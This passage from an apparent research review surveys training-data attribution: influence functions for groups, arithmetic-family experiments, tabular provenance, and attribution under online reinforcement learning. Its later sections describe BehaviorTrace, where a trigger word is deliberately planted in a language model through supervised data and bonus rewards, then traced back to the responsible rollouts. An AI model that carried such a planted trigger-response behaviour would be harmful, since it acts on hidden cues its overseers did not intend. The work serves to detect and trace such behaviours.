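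Summed influence scores underestimate a group's effect partly because influence functions use the curvature of the full dataset. Removing a group also removes the curvature its members supplied, so the weights move further than the sum predicts. If the loss is quadratic and a group supplies 80% of the curvature in some direction, the true shift in that direction is five times the predicted one. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where this pattern of underestimation does not hold, so the good rankings are not guaranteed.

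Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, found that sums can fail badly in neural networks. They removed groups of similar examples in six combinations of dataset and model. The correlation between the summed scores and the effects of retraining ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero in the harder cases. Their correction adds a second term to the predicted effect:

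$$\nabla L(q)^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_q\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac1n\sum_{i\in S}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$$

Here $\delta$ is the predicted shift in the weights after removing group $S$, and $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. Doubling the number of near-identical examples in the group doubles the first term but quadruples the second. The correction improved the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67.

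Redundancy also matters when choosing data. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3 on seven tasks, while a random choice gave 63.0. Choosing examples one at a time with the second term, which penalises redundancy, gave 66.9.

### Accurate scores that do not transfer

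In *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026), Lee and colleagues tested single blocks of text and whole families of data in the same experiments. They trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, mostly on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families with equal numbers of tokens:

- **Worked examples** solve a problem step by step in the format of the test.
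- **Primitive facts** are separate sums such as 88 × 2 = 176.
- **Verbal procedures** describe the steps in English.
- **Code traces** write the steps as lines of a program.

The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training. The main 152-million-parameter model solved all of them after a third of its training.

MAGIC scored blocks of 512 tokens. The clipped scores for the full run of the 86-million-parameter model had an LDS of 0.17 and 0.22 on two seeds. Each figure comes from retraining on only 12 subsets, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one.

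Scores for short stretches of training were much more accurate. Lee and colleagues continued training the 152-million-parameter model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints, and scored only the blocks used in those steps. They retrained 48 times per checkpoint, leaving out 1% of the blocks each time. The median LDS was 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the one where the model had just begun to solve test problems. The smaller model reached 0.97 to 0.99 over 25 steps, so model size does not explain the failure on the full run. In one set of tests on the smaller model, the LDS fell to 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400.

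Yet these accurate scores did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed only the batch size, optimiser or damping in the smaller model, the rankings of the same blocks correlated at −0.01 to 0.09. Between seeds, the correlations were 0.00 to 0.08.

The blocks' effects must have changed between the two settings, because errors in the scores cannot explain the disagreement. If effects add up, the LDS approximates the correlation between a method's scores and the true effects in that run. The LDS was at least 0.97 for windows with large batches and at least 0.84 for windows with a different optimiser, Muon. If the blocks had the same effects under both settings, the two rankings would have a correlation of roughly 0.8, but the measured correlation was 0.012.

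The accuracy test does not detect such changes because each retraining reuses the original run's randomness. The model therefore has the same weights as before when it reaches a given block, and it trains on almost the same blocks afterward. A new seed can change both the weights and the later blocks. In the earlier toy model, changing the training order likewise changed the sign of example A's influence.

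Averaging over many runs would help here, but a more accurate attribution method would not. If scores from two single runs have a correlation of 0.05, the averages of two separate sets of 19 runs would have a correlation of only 0.5, and reaching 0.9 would take 171 runs in each set.

### What repeated at the level of families

Each family's average score was close to zero and changed sign between checkpoints, so adding up the scores would not have given a repeatable result. But each family's frequency among the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks did repeat. The table gives these frequencies relative to chance for the checkpoint where the model first solved some test problems (17 of 200). The last column shows the results of a deletion test from the same checkpoint.

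| Family | Among most helpful, relative to chance | Among most harmful, relative to chance | Test problems solved after deletion, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 119, 126, 133 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 137, 139, 141 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 142, 143, 146 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 161, 163, 165 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 143, 146, 155 |

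Worked examples and primitive facts were over-represented at both extremes of the scores, at both model sizes and under different settings. Their blocks had unusually large effects, in both directions. This pattern can repeat even if the ranking within each family changes completely, because it depends only on how widely the scores spread.

The pattern changed with the stage of training. By the last of the four checkpoints, when the model solved 174 problems, web text had risen to about 0.8 times the share expected by chance. In fully trained 86-million-parameter models, web text also became more common among the helpful blocks and worked examples less common, perhaps because the models had already seen all the arithmetic but not the web text.

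For the deletion test, Lee and colleagues removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained for eight epochs on the rest. Without worked examples, the model solved no test problems. The losses from deleting each of the four arithmetic families followed the same order as the families' frequencies among the helpful blocks. Two orderings of four items match by chance one time in 24, so this is only modest evidence that the frequencies predict a family's overall value.

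The comparison with random deletion is also confounded by the share of arithmetic in the data, which falls from 50% to 43% when an arithmetic family is deleted and rises to 57% when web text is deleted. This shift alone might explain the small losses for code traces and verbal procedures, and the gain from deleting web text. The effect of deleting worked examples is far too large for that, though part of it probably comes from removing the test's format from the training data. Of the five comparisons with random deletion, only the one for worked examples passes a Bonferroni correction.

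All three deletion seeds started from the same checkpoint, and all four 152-million-parameter windows came from one training run. Most windows had only one seed. The family patterns therefore need testing on more models trained separately from the start.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, compared separately trained models. They scored each text by how far it moved the weights towards their final values, then tracked which topics had the highest and lowest scores. The patterns were similar across three seeds at 160 million parameters and across two of three at 410 million, where the third run had failed to train properly. Data order seemed to matter slightly more than starting weights.

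Science and technology texts became more common among the lowest scores as the smaller models trained, but less common as the larger models did. Nishida and colleagues judged the similarity between seeds from plotted curves, and did not test whether the scores predicted the effects of changing the training data.

### A smaller gain in tabular models

*From Behavior to Provenance* measured the benefit of grouping more directly. Its training set had 5,000 synthetic prediction tasks, each with a record of the mechanisms that generated it, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. For each mechanism, the study averaged the normalised scores of the tasks that used it. It measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between pairs of score lists.

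| Method | Ranking of tasks | Ranking of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.82 and 0.86 instead, without explaining the difference.)

Grouping helped every method, but only a little. The lists mix seeds and checkpoints, and the paper does not state how many lists there were or how many came from separate training runs. Checkpoints from one run would share errors that grouping cannot remove. The two columns are also not fully comparable, because one ranks thousands of tasks and the other ranks a much shorter list of mechanisms.

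Grouping also discarded useful information, because a single score for a group treats all its tasks alike. Among tasks with a misleading shortcut, removing those with the highest influence scores reduced performance by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for removing random tasks from the same group, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### When the model produces its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, receives rewards for them, and learns from the result before generating more. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* studied attribution in this setting with a test called BehaviorTrace, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word. A short supervised phase introduced the link, and bonus rewards for some early responses then strengthened it.

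The study trained three models with identical settings. It scored newly generated responses because the training logs did not include the original text. The scores in the table measure how well the gradient separates responses with the behaviour from those without it, after adjusting for fluency. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts that produced the behaviour | 100% | 40% | 70% |
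| Score from gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Same score, fresh responses from the same checkpoint | 0.446 | 0.526 | – |
| Score from gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

The runs lead to conflicting conclusions about direction and size, and the second run's result for direction disappeared with fresh responses. There are too few sets of responses to tell how much of the difference between runs comes from training and how much from the sampled responses.

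Grouping the responses by training step gave a much more repeatable but misleading result. On all three seeds, about 40% of the top-ranked responses had received the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. Ranking steps by the size of their gradient, which ignores the behaviour entirely, worked about as well. Under this training method, the model learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The bonuses created such differences, so the ranking mostly picked out the early steps in which the model learned anything at all.

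A smaller unit, the nonsense word alone, worked better. Its gradient pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for the behaviour on all three seeds. Using a single word may not help with behaviours such as flattery, which are spread across a whole response.

Online learning also raises the earlier problem that a model changed by removing one response goes on to collect different data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids most of this by measuring influence only within one round of data collection and training. For longer periods, Rege shows that the full effect has two parts:

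$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[\text{effect with later data fixed}] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c)$$

Here $c$ is a possible sequence of later data, $\dot Q(c)$ is the change in its probability, and $F(c)$ is the final result if it occurs. Suppose removing a response lowers the final reward by 0.02 when the later data stay fixed. Suppose the removal also raises the probability of a sequence with reward 0.9 by 0.1 and lowers the probability of one with reward 0.4 by the same amount. The change in probabilities adds 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.05 to the reward, so the full effect is −0.02 + 0.05 = +0.03.

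Rege proves that replaying fixed data cannot determine the second part in general, even if one replays every possible sequence. Determining it also requires knowing how the data would change if the model changed. The gap becomes small when the learning rates are small enough and the policy keeps trying every action.

An experiment in *RL-IF* by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) suggests the second part may sometimes matter little. They trained two simulated robots for two rounds, collecting new data each time they retrained. Including an estimate of the second part changed the LDS from 0.191 to 0.192 for one robot and left it at 0.218 for the other. But an LDS this low leaves most of the variation unexplained, two rounds give the effect little time to grow, and the estimate of the second part may have been poor.

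Changing data also makes it harder to average scores over runs, because a generated response, unlike a photograph in a fixed dataset, usually exists only in the run that produced it. Comparing runs therefore requires scoring something they share, such as a prompt or a type of response. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same set-up as BehaviorTrace, retraining without any of the responses that had received the bonus made the planted behaviour less common on all three seeds, by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference on any seed.
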